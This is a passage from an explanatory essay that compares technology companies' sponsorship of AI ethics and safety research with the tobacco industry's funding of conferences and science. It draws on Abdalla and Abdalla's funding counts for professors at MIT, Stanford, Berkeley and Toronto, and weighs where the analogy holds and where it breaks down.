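The tobacco industry also used conferences. Abdalla and Abdalla cite research showing that its symposia on second-hand smoke were more skewed and of lower quality than unsponsored ones. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

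For the modern half of the comparison, Abdalla and Abdalla chose 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. At least two had sponsored NeurIPS at the highest tier every year since 2015, and at least one had sponsored FAccT in each of its first three years. Of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019, all but one had an organiser who worked or had recently worked for one of the 14. The exception was about finance and featured the heads of AI at four big banks. These counts show that the companies were present but don't measure what effect they had.

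Abdalla and Abdalla also examined the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. The table shows how many had ever received a grant or award from one of the companies. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible shares because some professors' funding is unknown.

| Professors | Total | Funding known | Company-funded | Share of known | Possible share of all |
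|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 83 | 48 | 58% | 36–74% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 49 | 33 | 19 | 58% | 39–71% |

The paper stresses that a majority of the ethics researchers had taken company money. But they were no more likely to have taken it than AI researchers in general, so the table gives no evidence that companies were targeting ethics. The definition is also broad, since it would count a single small award from many years earlier. Adding past jobs, internships and student funding raises the share to 97 per cent for ethics researchers and 88 per cent for AI researchers, a difference of about three people in a group of 33.

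Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies intend to manipulate academics. They call their analogy with the tobacco industry imperfect and say they chose it partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction", which made early readers take conflicts of interest more seriously. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity*, Abdalla argued that anyone who thinks technology companies are different should justify that view. The two industries do differ in some ways that affect the comparison.

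### How well the comparison holds

Tobacco companies had more to lose from research on their product than AI companies do. They couldn't make a safe cigarette, so good evidence that smoking caused cancer threatened their whole business. An AI company that learns its chatbot gives dangerous advice can often improve the chatbot and sell a better product. The comparison fits better for research that might lead governments to restrict a whole type of system, or that shows a profitable use to be harmful in itself, because companies would have the most reason to discourage it.

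Outsiders can check some AI research quickly. If a company says that a training method makes a freely available model more honest, a university group can test the claim without waiting decades for people to fall ill. Outsiders can't test claims about an unreleased model or private usage records unless the company gives them access. Checking helps much more against biased findings than against an agenda effect, because there is nothing to check if nobody has done the study.

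The 1954 advertisement and the research council were joint efforts by competing companies. AI developers also compete, and each can gain from research that exposes faults in another's model. That should protect criticism of a single product, but not criticism of the whole industry. Despite their rivalry, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon jointly founded the Partnership on AI, which promised to study AI's effects on society. The human rights group Access Now later left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. A company can also act alone, as Coca-Cola did when it got a session at the congress in Rio without help from its competitors.

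AI companies do much of the research themselves, while the tobacco council paid outside scientists. This makes the companies' involvement easier to see, since papers list authors' employers, but it also gives them more direct control over the research. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

Refusing sponsorship, the usual remedy in public health, is less useful in machine learning. The Public Health Association of Australia refuses sponsorship from companies whose profits depend on harmful products. If NeurIPS refused sponsorship from AI developers, their employees would still write and review papers. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest requiring financial independence only from people who study technology's effects on society, while allowing company money for technical problems. Safety research doesn't fit neatly into either category,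 because much of it is technical work on the dangers of the funder's own product.

### Companies that call for safety research

Tobacco companies publicly denied that smoking was dangerous, whereas several AI developers say their technology could be dangerous and call for more work on safety. This is a good reason to doubt that the developers want to keep the whole subject off conference programmes. The 1954 advertisement shows that public promises alone prove little. But the AI developers also publish a lot of alignment research, while the tobacco council mostly avoided the question it was supposed to answer.

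Coca-Cola is a closer comparison for AI developers. Exercise is good for people, and the scientists the company supported may have believed what they said. Coca-Cola still benefited when speakers at a congress discussed exercise instead of sugar. An AI developer could sincerely want more alignment research and also benefit if that research drew attention away from biased products or the treatment of data workers. Sponsorship would then make alignment more visible and other parts of responsible AI less visible.

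Silva's counts give this idea only limited support, since the shares of ethics and safety papers both rose. The share of ethics papers could still have risen more slowly because attention was diverted. To find out, researchers would need to know which projects companies had declined to fund. In the tobacco industry's case, that information came out only through the courts.
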